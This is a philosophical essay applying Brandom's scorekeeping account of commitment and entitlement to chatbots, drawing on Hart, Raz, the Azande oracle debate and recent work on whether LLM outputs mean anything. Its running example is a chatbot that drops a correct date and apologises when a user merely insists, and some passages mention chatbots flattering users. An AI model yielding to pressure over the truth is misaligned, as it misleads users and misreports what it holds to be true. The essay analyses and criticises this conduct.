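| Move | Chatbot's commitment | Is it entitled? | Does the librarian agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for the date | None | – | – |
| The chatbot says 1932 | 1932 | Yes, it may have a source | Yes |
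| The user insists on 1934 | 1932 | Yes, he gave no reason to doubt it | Yes |
| The chatbot says he is right | 1934 | No, he had no authority to pass on | No |

Brandom uses these columns to explain knowledge. Treating someone as knowing something means attributing a commitment to her, considering her entitled to it, and sharing it. The chatbot did not know the date at first but knew it by the end, by the user's score, whereas by the librarian's score it knew the date at first and then replaced a true claim with a false one.

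The two scores agree throughout about the chatbot's commitments but differ about its entitlements and the facts. Brandom compares commitment to obligation and entitlement to permission, but Laurier (2021), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that this comparison cannot be right. The last line of the librarian's table suggests one difference between the two pairs. We normally assume that people are permitted to do what they are obliged to do, but the chatbot is committed to 1934 without being entitled to it. Laurier also doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all, and would explain inference through entitlements and the commitments that speakers acknowledge. If he is right, the scorekeepers agree about what the chatbot acknowledged, and their only normative disagreement is about entitlement.

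A scorekeeper also has to work out what follows from a claim, using her own beliefs. The librarian knows that Hall replaced Reed as mayor in 1933, so if the bridge opened in 1934, it must have opened under Hall. By her score, the chatbot is committed to the bridge having opened under Hall, even if it says, when asked, that Reed was mayor at the time. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, describes this as keeping two sets of books. In one, she records what the speaker acknowledges, which helps her predict what it will say next. In the other, she records what she thinks it is really committed to, which she needs to assess what it has said. She can record Reed in one and Hall in the other without being inconsistent, and the chatbot may just not know when Hall took office. The user has never heard of either mayor, so neither of his books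 includes them.

The earlier interpreters could not tell whether the chatbot had changed its mind or still believed the bridge opened in 1932 and was hiding it. The scorekeepers do not need to know, because a liar takes responsibility for a claim just as a sincere speaker does. The chatbot is committed to 1934 either way. But an actor who says "The bridge opened in 1934" on stage does not take on that commitment, so the scorekeepers still have to decide whether the chatbot was performing. Before filling in their tables, the user and the librarian both assumed that it was making claims, and that assumption brought in the standard that a claim needs entitlement.

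### From sanctions to correct scores

Brandom distinguishes normative statuses from normative attitudes. A commitment that someone actually has is a status, and taking someone to have it is an attitude. He explains statuses by attitudes. But if having such an attitude requires thinking "he has committed himself to 1934", then Brandom has used thought to explain the norms that were supposed to explain thought.

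Brandom's first answer uses sanctions. To attribute a commitment to someone is to be disposed to punish him if he does not keep it. Punishment can be a beating or exclusion from a gathering. According to Lauer, it covers any response that makes the behaviour less likely in future, so creatures without language or any concept of a rule could punish one another. Brandom thinks this layer of the explanation is available but optional.

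John Haugeland described a simple community whose members are born with a tendency to imitate one another, to encourage imitation and to discourage anything unusual. They gradually settle into shared habits and keep them going by punishing departures. Lauer is willing to call these habits norms, but he points out that a flock of hens maintains its pecking order in much the same way.

The community as a whole also cannot get its own habits wrong. This is fine for greetings and folk dances, where the right way is whatever everybody accepts, but not for dates. If everyone came to believe that the bridge opened in 1934, everyone would be mistaken.

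Brandom therefore says that what a speaker is committed and entitled to depends on how people *ought* to keep score, not on how they do. Otherwise a mistake that everyone made would become correct, and the account would be a form of regularism about scorekeepers. In his view the practice itself allows for such mistakes. Each scorekeeper already distinguishes what a speaker acknowledges from what the speaker is really committed to, and can apply this distinction to anyone, including her own past self. The user and the librarian both make it, although they disagree about where the error is. Brandom says that all perspectives share "the structure, not the content" of the difference between being right and being taken to be right.

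This explains how people can treat a date as something anyone might get wrong. But the user's score has the same structure as the librarian's, so the structure does not show whose score is correct.

### John, Emma and the word "red"

Hattiangadi argues that Brandom's account fails by the standard he sets for others. She imagines two members of a community that has sanctions but no concepts yet. John points at something and says "That's red," and Emma attributes commitments to him. Since she has no concepts, this can only mean that she becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances and not in others. John is later punished, and Hattiangadi asks whether this was for breaking a commitment to say "That's not blue" or a commitment to say "That's not grue."

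To make the problem concrete, suppose that Emma hits John whenever he calls a berry blue after calling it red. Here are two standards that she might be enforcing:

- Never call the same thing both red and blue.
- Until the end of this year, never call the same thing both red and blue. After that, never call the same thing both red and green.

Every punishment Emma has given so far fits both standards. The gerrymandering objection to John's record of speaking therefore also applies to Emma's record of punishing, which fits just as many standards.

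Brandom cannot choose the first standard on the ground that it fits Emma's disposition to hit John for the same offence next year, because Emma can make mistakes too. Suppose that at dusk John picks up a different berry, which is blue, and says "That's blue." Emma takes it for the red one and hits him. We want to say that he did nothing wrong, but if Emma's dispositions determine the standard, he broke it, because she is disposed to hit him in just this sort of situation. Brandom himself raises this objection against dispositional theories of meaning, and he says of punishment that "there is no such thing as the regularity" it reinforces.

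Perhaps Emma punishes John *because* she thinks he has broken a commitment. Then her blow at dusk was a mistake by her own standard. But there must also be a standard for when it is correct to attribute that commitment. If she follows this second standard by grasping a rule, we can ask what makes her understanding of the rule correct, and the regress begins again.

Hattiangadi concludes that Brandom offers "at best a sophisticated dispositionalism". But she says his account of inference could be built on top of a dispositional theory of meaning, if such a theory could be made to work.

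### Is the circle harmful?

Brandom replies that a punishment can be a change in what someone is entitled to do, rather than a beating. A club might punish a member who breaks its rules by taking away her vote at the next meeting. She has lost her vote even if a careless teller counts it. Chess works like this throughout, since one move affects which other moves are allowed. Brandom says that in such a practice it is "norms all the way down". If so, the punishments can't be described as mere behaviour, and there is no purely behavioural record for a rival standard to fit.

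Hattiangadi's question still applies to Emma, however. If Emma punishes John by withdrawing an entitlement, something must make it that entitlement and not a slightly different one. Her dispositions would fit several entitlements, and a thought about entitlements would require concepts. Hattiangadi also quotes Brandom's reply to earlier critics, in which creatures who cannot yet talk treat one another's actions as incorrect by beating each other with sticks.

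Lauer discusses a separate worry from John McDowell, that a practice could have everything Brandom describes and still be "just a game". Chess has an elaborate system of permissions, but its moves aren't about anything. Passing the ball in football involves the players' surroundings as well as permissions, but a player who passes the ball isn't saying anything. Lauer thinks the two sets of books answer this worry, because players who judge one another's moves by how things really are, regardless of what anyone accepts, are treating those moves as true or false.

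"Norms all the way down" could also mean that creatures like Emma can perceive norms that already exist. Hattiangadi objects that Brandom thinks people make their norms, and that he would find such a power mysterious. The phrase could instead mean that outside interpreters supply the missing norms, a view the next section discusses. Hattiangadi replies that the practices of creatures without language would then depend on the language of whoever described them, which reverses Brandom's order of explanation. Or Brandom could treat norms as basic and decline to explain them. McDowell also declines to explain them, but he argues that the regress rests on the mistaken idea that a thought always needs a further interpretation. Brandom accepts the problem and promises to solve it, so Hattiangadi thinks he can't decline.

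Some circles of this kind are harmless. A banknote, for example, is valuable because people take it to be valuable. Hattiangadi notes that this explanation works because people's beliefs about money already have content. Brandom is trying to explain how any belief gets its content, so he can't rely on beliefs in the same way.

Whether the circularity in his account is a problem depends on what we want the account to do. Lauer defends the modest aim of saying, without mentioning meaning or belief, what people must do to count as talking. He compares this to saying what counts as a proper serve or as winning a set, which explains tennis even though giving the explanation is not playing tennis. An account of assertion in terms of commitments and entitlements can succeed at this aim even if it leaves those norms unexplained, since every theory has to take something as basic.

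The circle is a bigger problem if we hoped to discover a norm by observing behaviour. To learn the standard for "red" from Emma's blows, we have to know which blows were mistakes, and for that we need the standard. We have the same problem when we watch users correct a chatbot. The user in the bridge example "corrected" a true answer, and an interpreter who relied on his correction would wrongly conclude that 1934 was right.

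### Do language models only conform to patterns?

Sambrotta's *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* (2026) supports the article it discusses, which uses Brandom's ideas to argue that language models do not understand language. On this view, a model's outputs match the patterns of good inference, but the model does not follow norms of inference. Even outputs indistinguishable from a competent speaker's would not show that the model understood them.

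Sambrotta contrasts training a model with the way children learn to talk. An adult who corrects a child treats the child as committed to something and answerable for it, whereas developers adjust a model so that it reproduces statistical patterns. He accepts that post-training adds correction of a sort, but holds that a model masters only "statistical norms governing token co-occurrence", or norms about which words go together.

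This describes the first stage of training better than the second. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, set out the usual mathematics of learning from human ratings. People compare replies, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give a number *r* to each reply. For each comparison, training reduces

loss = −ln σ(*r*<sub>preferred</sub> − *r*<sub>other</sub>), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>).

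Suppose a rater prefers the reply that accepts 1934 to one that keeps to 1932. If the reward model gives them rewards of 1 and 0, σ(1) is about 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it gives them 0 and 1, σ(−1) is about 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training pushes it towards the first pair. The developers then train the chatbot to produce replies with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved before. This makes replies like the ones raters preferred more likely, whether or not their words often occur together in the original text.

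This is a sanction by Lauer's broad definition, because it makes some performances more likely and others less likely. It shares the weakness Hattiangadi found in Emma's blows, since the rater's choice fits both "prefer agreement" and "prefer politeness". It also fits "prefer the right date" if the rater wrongly believed the date was 1934.

The attitudes of the people doing the correcting give Sambrotta better support. A parent thinks that a child who is learning to talk has committed itself to something, but a rater who clicks on the better of two replies need not think this of the model. This difference concerns raters, though, and users who argue with a finished chatbot often treat it as having made a claim that it should defend or take back.

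A statistical explanation of a model's outputs also doesn't show that they aren't commitments. A person's remarks can be explained in terms of nerve cells and still be commitments. Brandom's argument against regularism is that regularities don't amount to norms, which is compatible with regular behaviour being subject to norms. Sambrotta therefore needs his further claim that models lack the status of participants, and he says that their behaviour cannot settle this.

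He prefers to classify chatbot outputs as simulations of assertion, which users treat as assertions in a kind of make-believe. He calls them "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although nobody takes on the commitments. This is close to the reading on which the chatbot was performing, except that here the user does the pretending and may not realise it. He also considers whether chatbots assert things on behalf of someone else, as a press officer does, but in ordinary use he finds nobody who clearly takes responsibility for the content. Another option is that they are like toddlers who have partly mastered assertion, but he thinks chatbots respond to a different kind of norm.

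Arai and Tsugawa think Brandom's account suits language models. Some theories explain what words mean by what speakers intend, so we would have to find out whether models have intentions before applying them. Others explain a sentence's meaning by the conditions under which it is true. Arai and Tsugawa say that truth for a model is relative to its training data, so these theories would imply that models produce meaningless language, a result Arai and Tsugawa find counterintuitive. Brandom starts from the public roles of sentences, so his account can be applied without deciding whether models have minds.

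Sambrotta would not accept that starting point, because he disputes that a model's sentences mean anything *as it uses them*. An account that is neutral about intentions also still has to specify who is committed to what. On Brandom's view, "The bridge opened in 1932" can have a meaning because of its place among other English sentences, even if the model that produced it isn't committed to anything.

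Arai and Tsugawa also propose that truth for language models is a matter of consensus, partly established through human ratings. This fits Haugeland's community better than it fits Brandom's account of dates. If every rater preferred 1934, the consensus would be 1934, but the librarian would still be right to score it as false. They acknowledge tensions between inferentialism and the way models process language. This one concerns truth itself, and someone who wants to keep Brandom's view of objectivity should give up the consensus theory.

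### Being scored, keeping score and being held to it

*Keeping score of pragmatic inferentialism*, a blog post about Brandom, asks what observable signs would show that a group of animals was keeping score in his sense. For language models, the question is easier to approach if we split it into whether we can keep score on a model, whether the model keeps score on others, and whether anyone can hold it to the commitments we attribute to it.

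We can clearly score some models, since the user and the librarian did. Scoring is useful only if the outputs have fairly stable consequences. If the chatbot says 1932, it should also deny that anyone drove across the newly opened bridge in 1930, and work out the bridge's age correctly. A chatbot that contradicted itself in every other reply would be hard to score, although the scorekeeper could still record the contradictions. This requirement is easy to meet, however. As Lauer notes, we can also assess the signs in a book by norms, although the book does not understand them.

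Keeping score on others is more demanding, and we can test for it. Suppose the chatbot has learned from a reliable source that the bridge opened in 1932. We tell it that Ben believes the bridge opened in 1934, and that Ben correctly says his mother was born in the year it opened. The chatbot should answer 1934 if we ask what year Ben would give for his mother's birth, and 1932 if we ask when she was really born. A system that tracks both Ben's beliefs and the facts should keep these answers distinct, even when we change the names, dates and subject.

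Entitlement needs a separate test. We could give the chatbot ten claims, four of them from a single guidebook, let it draw conclusions, and later tell it that the guidebook is a forgery. A good scorekeeper would stop relying on those four claims and on any conclusion that depends on them, but keep the other six. It should also treat anyone who repeats one of the four as no longer entitled to it, even though the claim might still be true.

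Consistent success, particularly on new combinations of claims, would be evidence that models have some sensitivity to inference. It would not satisfy Sambrotta, who could say that the model was only conforming to the pattern of good scorekeeping. But no performance could satisfy him, so a poor result would not be the real reason for his verdict. The model could also produce the right score by predicting what a human scorekeeper would write. Its answers would not show whether it applies a standard itself or predicts how others would apply one, just as Emma's disposition to punish did not show which standard she was applying.

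Someone who is answerable for a claim should defend or withdraw it when challenged, depending on how good the challenge is. The chatbot in the bridge example withdrew 1932 even though the user gave no reason, which is evidence against its being answerable. We could compare how it responds to bare insistence and to a photograph of a dated plaque, both when the user is right and when he is wrong. If it gives way equally in all these cases, it is not treating evidence as relevant to what it is entitled to say.

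Withdrawing a claim also has consequences. If the chatbot had said that Reed opened the bridge in 1932 and that Hall became mayor in 1933, accepting 1934 as the opening date should lead it to reconsider whether Reed opened the bridge. If it accepts the new date but repeats that Reed was in office at the opening, it has changed one reply without changing the commitments that go with it. We can check for this again twenty messages later, when the date comes up in passing and the user is no longer insisting on it.

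These tests show whether a model behaves as an answerable speaker would, but not whether anyone has the right to demand an answer from it or whether a penalty would mean anything to it. A later section on sanctions and assertion discusses those questions. The tests are also hard to extend beyond one conversation. A chatbot without memory of past conversations begins the next one with no record of having accepted 1934. If the librarian shows it the transcript and asks it to withdraw the claim, it may well do so, but it might do the same with a transcript from a different chatbot.

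## Whether an interpreter can describe a norm without adopting it

The user and the librarian kept score on the chatbot as members of a practice in which giving a date counts as making a claim. Someone who studies an unfamiliar people, or an auditor who reads a chatbot's logs, starts outside the practice she is describing. In the last chapter of *Making It Explicit*, Brandom argues that describing a group's norms is itself a way of keeping score on its members, so she may not be able to report the norms without taking a stand on them.

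### From outside interpretation to scorekeeping

Brandom's argument answers two questions about such an interpreter:

- What is she doing when she takes a group to have norms?
- What is it about the group's behaviour that makes it correct for her to take them this way?

Suppose she is watching traders in a market, who touch a post when they settle on a price. If a trader touches the post and then asks for more, the others shout at him. Applied to this market, the argument runs as follows:

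1. If she wants to say that touching the post is a promise, and not just that shouting often follows a change of price, she has to treat the trader as owing his goods at the agreed price, whether or not he hands them over.
2. The record of shouting fits many accounts of what he owes. To choose one, she has to judge which shouts were justified.
3. She has to state the debt in her own words, such as "He must sell the goat for six coins", and use her own beliefs to work out what follows from it.
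4. She is now attributing commitments and entitlements to the traders, and distinguishing what each of them admits from what he really owes. The traders do the same to one another.

The interpreter began as an outside observer but has ended up keeping score, as the traders do. One difference is that she puts into words what they may only do in practice. But if their language has words for owing and claiming, they can describe one another as fully as she can, and this difference disappears too.

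The argument depends on the premise that nobody can attribute a commitment without taking a normative attitude of her own. An interpreter might try to avoid this by saying only that the traders *treat* the man as owing the goat. According to Shapiro (2004), in *Brandom on the Normativity of Meaning*, Brandom thinks this fails because attributing such an attitude to the traders also means taking a normative attitude towards them. In Brandom's words, quoted by Shapiro, the interpreter "thereby undertakes commitments to various sorts of assessments of propriety of performance".

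If the premise is true, nobody can derive norms from a description of behaviour in wholly non-normative terms, even one that covers every disposition. Brandom again answers the second question by saying that commitments depend on how people ought to keep score, and he does not conclude that the interpreter makes the norms up. An auditor who asked which facts in a chatbot's log made her reading correct would therefore get a further norm instead of a fact about the log.

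Shapiro argues that Brandom conflates explaining what we do when we take a remark to have a certain meaning with explaining what it is for the remark to have that meaning. When we call a berry poisonous, for example, we are usually warning people not to eat it, but its chemistry is what makes it poisonous. Similarly, attributing a norm to a system might always involve the interpreter's own assessments, while something else, perhaps in the system's workings or history, makes the attribution true. Brandom's argument about the interpreter does not rule this out.

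The same confusion affects Brandom's contrast between animals and speakers. He says that when we treat an animal as acting for reasons, the norms derive from our attitudes, whereas the norms of a community of speakers derive from its members' attitudes. Shapiro agrees with the philosopher Allan Gibbard that "derives" has a different sense in each case. For the animal, the word concerns what we are doing when we interpret the animal, and for the speakers, it concerns what their having norms consists in. We may be mixing up the same two questions if we ask whether a chatbot's norms are its own or borrowed from us.

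Jürgen Habermas raised a different doubt, about whether scorekeeping is what participants do. In his reply, *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, Brandom describes the issue as whether scorekeeping involves a genuine second-person point of view or only an observer's. A trader accused of cheating can argue back, and the other traders may have to withdraw the accusation. He has no such chance with someone taking notes from a balcony. The auditor is in the observer's position, since she can write "committed to 1934" beside a reply without giving the chatbot a chance to dispute it. If talk between participants requires that chance, she is doing only part of what they do.

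### Hart and Raz on reporting rules

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two points of view on rules. People who accept a rule and use it to guide and criticise conduct take the internal point of view. An observer who describes the rule without accepting it takes the external one.

Hart described an extreme version of the external view, in which the observer records only regularities. She might watch a traffic light and report that cars will probably stop when it turns red. Her predictions could be excellent, but she would have left out that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop and as grounds for criticising anyone who doesn't.

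A more moderate observer can report that the drivers accept the rule without accepting it herself. Hart thought that people show they accept a rule by criticising departures from it, demanding that others keep to it, and admitting that such criticism is justified. Her report is about a norm, but she is describing the drivers, not telling anyone to stop.

Joseph Raz pointed out a further kind of statement in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). He imagines telling a vegetarian friend at dinner, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." In the example, Raz is not a vegetarian and doesn't think the meat is a reason to avoid the dish. He is saying what his friend should do from the vegetarian point of view. Such a detached statement uses the language of someone who accepts the norm, but the speaker doesn't endorse it. Lawyers often speak this way about laws they think are bad, and Hart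 later accepted that his account needed to include such statements.

### A foolish game

Suppose that an observer watches people take turns naming towns. Each town must begin with the last letter of the one before, and a player who names a town that has already come up is out. She thinks this is a silly way to spend an evening. Ann repeats a town, and the observer could describe what happened in several ways:

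| Kind of statement | Example | Does the speaker accept the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme external | "Players who repeat a town usually leave the circle" | No |
| Moderate external | "They accept a rule against repeating a town" | No |
| Detached | "Ann is out", said by the observer | No |
| Internal | "Ann is out", said by another player | Yes |

The observer's detached statement shows that she can apply a norm without approving of it. Brandom can agree, because his scorekeepers also attribute commitments that they don't share. He could add that the observer has still assessed Ann's move, as his premise requires. On this reading, the premise requires very little, because someone can assess a move by a rule while thinking that nobody has any reason to follow it.

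The premise is harder to accept if it means that the observer must take Ann to be really bound. This hardly matters in a parlour game, but suppose the observer is describing a code of honour that requires a man to kill anyone who insults his family. She can say that the code requires him to fight his neighbour without thinking that he really has an obligation to do so, and most of us would say that he hasn't. Raz's account describes her position better than one on which she attributes a genuine obligation to him.

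### Reasoning from someone else's rule

The observer doesn't need to accept the players' rule, but she does need to reason from it. Suppose one player has said "Istanbul". Several turns later, after "Quebec", Ben says "Constantinople". The observer might argue that Constantinople is Istanbul, so Ben has named a town that had already come up, and he is out. To reach this conclusion, she needs a fact about geography and some logic as well as the rule.

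She cannot report all of the logic in the same detached way, because a reporter has to use some norms of inference herself. She could say that *by the players' lights*, anyone who repeats a town is out and Ben has repeated a town. But she still has to draw an inference to reach the verdict that by their lights Ben is out. If she adds the principle behind that inference to her list of things the players accept, she needs another inference to apply it. Lewis Carroll made this point in 1895 with a story about a tortoise who accepts every premise of an argument, and every principle that Achilles adds to it, but never draws the conclusion.

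The norms an interpreter reasons with need not be the norms she is reporting. Some mathematicians reject the rule that every statement is either true or false, but a logician who accepts it can still use her own reasoning to work out what follows in their system. An interpreter therefore relies on her own norms to describe a foreign one, without having to endorse it or project her opinions onto the people she studies.

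The observer again risks projection when her way of reasoning leads to a different verdict from the players'. They may say that Ben is still in, because in their game a new name counts as a new town. If nobody had used two names for one town before, the evening's play fits both versions of the rule. The observer can ask the players what they meant, and they may have a ready answer. If they have never thought about it, her statement that Ben is out extends their rule in the way that seemed natural to her, rather than reporting a settled norm.

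### The auditor's detached verdicts

An auditor of the bridge chatbot can easily make detached statements. She can say that accepting 1934 was an error by the standard of truth and a success by the standard of agreeing with users. Both statements are correct, and she can make them without supporting either standard. She could also say that both replies about the date were faultless by the standard of writing only even numbers.

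Detached statements therefore do not settle which norm to read the chatbot's output by. In the game, the observer had a reason to report the rule about towns because the players accepted it. To have a similar reason, the auditor would need a moderate external statement, such as "This chatbot accepts the standard of truth."

Hart's signs of acceptance are hard to interpret here. Suppose the chatbot's first answer is correct, but it then switches to 1934 and apologises for its mistake. The apology uses the vocabulary of truth and seems to admit that a criticism was justified, but it follows the user's opinion rather than the actual date. A courtier who wants to please the king might likewise apologise for errors he has not made. The auditor has to decide whether the chatbot is acknowledging a standard or only producing words that often follow a complaint.

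The same difficulty arises with people. Hart's observer recognises criticism and admissions because she already understands much of what the drivers say. If she knew only their sounds and movements, several standards would fit what she observed, as they did with Emma's blows. So the auditor can state a norm without adopting it, but she cannot find out which norm a group accepts until she has interpreted some of its behaviour as criticism.

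### The dispute over Azande oracles

Anthropologists long argued about this problem. E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among the Azande of central Africa in the 1920s, described how they consulted a poison oracle. They gave poison to a chicken, asked whether a witch had made someone ill, and judged the answer by whether the bird died. Often they then reversed the question and tested a second bird. If the two results conflicted, they might say that someone had broken a taboo or gathered the wrong poison. Evans-Pritchard ran his own household by the oracle and found it as satisfactory as any other method. He could therefore follow the practice and describe it in detail without believing in witches.

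The anthropologist Overing writes in *Introduction* that Evans-Pritchard thought these beliefs were logical but mistaken. The philosopher Peter Winch challenged this in a 1964 article, "Understanding a Primitive Society". According to Overing, Winch argued that what people count as real depends on their society's shared ways of talking. If so, someone who judges the oracle by the standards of European science is applying one practice's standards to another. Winch thought Zande rites could express an attitude to misfortune and need not be a failed technique for controlling it.

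The disagreement is clearest over how witchcraft is inherited. The Azande held that a man gets it from his father. Evans-Pritchard inferred that if one man is a witch, all the men in his clan must be witches, since they are all related through the male line. The Azande followed the argument but did not accept its conclusion, and in practice they treated only a known witch's close male relatives as witches.

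An observer who wants to make a detached statement can apply her own logic to Zande premises and say "By Zande beliefs, the whole clan are witches", or follow Zande practice and say "By Zande beliefs, only his close relatives are". Winch would prefer the second, because he thought a European who presses for the first pushes Zande thought where it would not naturally go. Evans-Pritchard's defenders could answer that the Azande seem to mean what they say about fathers and sons, and that people can fail to draw a conclusion that follows from their beliefs.

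Winch's critics doubted that an interpreter can suspend her own standards so completely. Martin Hollis argued that she needs a "bridgehead", a set of simple beliefs and rules of inference that she assumes she shares with the people she is studying. Without it, she could not translate enough of what they say to discover that they disagree with her about witches. Alasdair MacIntyre argued that even calling Zande beliefs reasonable for people without modern science requires us to use our own criteria. Both arguments are compatible with Winch's practical advice to question our reading before we question the people, because an interpreter can rely on a bridgehead about chickens and fathers and still be wrong about what the oracle is for.

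### Apparently irrational AI

Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare this dispute about other cultures with a puzzle about language models, which can be very impressive yet behave in ways that seem irrational. They argue that pragmatic, pluralist approaches from the social sciences can help us understand the models. They also think these approaches help us tell when it is appropriate to regard behaviour as irrational and explain it in non-rational terms.

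An approach is pluralist if it allows several kinds of explanation for the same behaviour, and pragmatic if the choice between them depends on what we want to know. In a well-known example from Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981), a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton said that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than, say, newsagents.

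We can divide questions about the chatbot in the same way. One question is why it accepted 1934 and not 1936. The user said 1934, and it may be enough to explain the chatbot's choice by what it took the user to want. Another question is why it accepts users' dates at all, when a sister model refuses them. A developer would probably learn more about that from the history of its training, and this explanation doesn't need to present the chatbot as having a reason.

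To decide when a rational explanation has stopped being useful, we could compare two kinds of change to the conversation. Some changes would matter to a reasonable speaker, and others would not. Suppose that an auditor runs the bridge dispute many times and gets these invented results:

| | User types normally | User types in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| User gives no reason | Accepts 1934 in 39% of runs | Accepts 1934 in 80% of runs |
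| User says he has seen a dated plaque | Accepts 1934 in 41% of runs | Accepts 1934 in 82% of runs |

The plaque makes a difference of 2 percentage points and the capitals 41. If the chatbot were weighing evidence about the bridge, we would expect the plaque to matter more. The effect of capital letters on the model seems to explain the pattern better than the model's reasons for believing the 1934 date.

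But capitals often mean that someone is angry. If the chatbot's goal is to please its users, it has a good reason to give way to the angry ones. The same behaviour seems irrational if its goal is the truth. The auditor would do better to vary something that matters to neither goal, such as whether there are one or two spaces before the date. If two spaces made the chatbot accept 1934 twice as often, a non-rational explanation would be much more convincing.

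Even then, an ingenious interpreter might find a reason. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher much more reliably when the hidden message was a likely sentence, although the decoding procedure was the same for an unlikely one. This suggests that it was partly producing probable text, not just applying the procedure. The interpreter might compare the model to a clerk who guesses the likelier word because he can't read a smudged letter. But the clerk's reason for guessing depends on his uncertainty about the message, and the model's letters were not smudged. The interpreter should therefore look for something else that could have made the model uncertain. If she finds nothing, she is assuming uncertainty only to save her rational explanation.

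### Readings chosen for a purpose

One objection to this approach is that an interpreter who chooses a reading to serve a purpose has not found it in the behaviour. A company that wants to sell a chatbot could call its replies polite concessions, and a regulator could call the same replies falsehoods, but neither seems to have discovered anything about the chatbot by doing so.

A pragmatist can reply that our purposes determine which question we ask, but not its answer. The priest's interests had no effect on where the money was. Similarly, a developer may ask about capital letters because she wants to fix a fault, but her purpose doesn't affect what proportion of runs end in agreement. If typing in capitals made no difference to that proportion, her explanation would be wrong, however useful it would have been to her.

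This reply works when people are answering different questions, but it works less well when they give different answers to the same question. "It still believed the bridge opened in 1932" and "It had come to believe the bridge opened in 1934" cannot both be true of the chatbot at the same time, even if the first helps a regulator and the second helps a company's lawyers. A pluralist could say there is no fact about what it believed, but then she has accepted the indeterminacy and should not tell either the regulator or the lawyers that their reading is true.

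The reply also doesn't cover the choice of a standard. A library that wants reliable dates has a good reason to judge the chatbot's replies by their truth, and it can discover from the transcripts that the chatbot fails in 80 per cent of disputes. But the library brought that standard to the transcripts rather than finding it there. A company that runs a role-playing game could apply a different standard to the same transcripts and make an equally genuine discovery about how often the chatbot stays in character.

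## Norms taken from public language, training and design

The library chose to judge the chatbot by whether its dates were true, and the role-playing company chose a different standard. But they may not have been free to choose, because any of four facts outside the chatbot's behaviour might already supply a standard for its replies. Its words belong to a public language, people's ratings shaped its habits, its developer has probably written down how it should behave, and its users treat its replies as claims.

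### Do a chatbot's sentences mean anything?

When the chatbot writes "The bridge opened in 1934", we would normally say that the sentence is false because of what the English words mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that it means anything. They argue as follows:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions and other attitudes.
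2. Language models do not have these attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models are meaningless.

If they are right, the chatbot's sentence is neither true nor false.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with cases of ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call her remark false, so her intention must help settle which kind of bat she was talking about. They extend the point to all words, because the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages and something about the speaker has to connect her marks to one of them. The attitudes that make this connection can be implicit, so a child can have them without knowing what a convention is.

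To support the second premise, they point out that a language model works on numbers that stand for tokens, which often don't line up with words, and that the same kind of network could process proteins or brain scans. They add that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether the text is about animals or sport, but this is true only of the first step. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that current models then replace each word's starting code with one that depends on the surrounding words. A model can therefore distinguish the two kinds of bat, although this doesn't show that it intends to talk about either.

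Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

- What chatbots write is meaningful.
- It is meaningful only if chatbots have intentions to communicate.
- Chatbots have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give up the first claim. Stone and Stojnić accept the third, because training rewards a chatbot for producing suitable text and not for conveying a particular message. They reject the second, so the premise they dispute is the first one in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument.

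Stone and Stojnić's best evidence comes from slips of the tongue. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats", has said something false and would lose the point in a quiz. Similarly, if a doctor sends a nurse a text about a test at 4pm that was meant for the doctor's child, a nurse who acts on it can fairly claim to have followed instructions. Stone and Stojnić conclude that a word gets its meaning from its history and from the mental process that selected it, whatever the speaker had in mind. They argue that language models also acquire words from a history of human use and select them by a suitable process. They compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs are chess moves even though it doesn't intend to follow the rules.

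Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the quiz contestant and the doctor have other intentions, such as the intention to speak English. The slips show that a speaker doesn't need a specific intention for each word, but not that a system with no intentions at all can use words meaningfully. Stone and Stojnić's account of word selection is meant to justify this further claim. It explains why a chatbot's sentence differs from a word-shaped mark that a wave leaves in the sand, since the wave did not select the mark from anything it had learned.

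Pronouns are harder for them to explain. They say that conventions settle what a pronoun refers to, as in "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him." If Liz poked someone because of the tickling, "him" is Phil, but if the sentence compares two things done to the same person, "him" is Stanley. This rule works only once we know how the two halves connect. In a person, the process that produced the sentence could settle that. A chatbot's workings might also settle it, but researchers would have to check this for each sentence.

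This problem doesn't arise for "The bridge opened in 1934" if the conversation has already identified the bridge, so Stone and Stojnić better explain why the sentence is false. Its standard of truth comes from English speakers, whose language existed before anyone built or interpreted the chatbot.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that models are not sensitive to meaning, using the example of a community whose language, English\*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs as a model trained on English. But someone who thinks that meaning depends on history can accept this example. On that view, the two models' words would mean different things because they came from different communities, just as two identical banknotes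 can differ in value if one is a forgery.

The gerrymandering objection also applies to the community's past use of its words, but it affects what people say equally, so it gives us no special reason to doubt a chatbot's words. A more important limit, which the anti-normativists stressed, is that a sentence's meaning doesn't oblige anyone to say what is true. Stone and Stojnić separate what a sentence means from whether the chatbot asserted it. They also think that truth would not excuse a chatbot that flattered its users to keep them talking.

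### What training selects for

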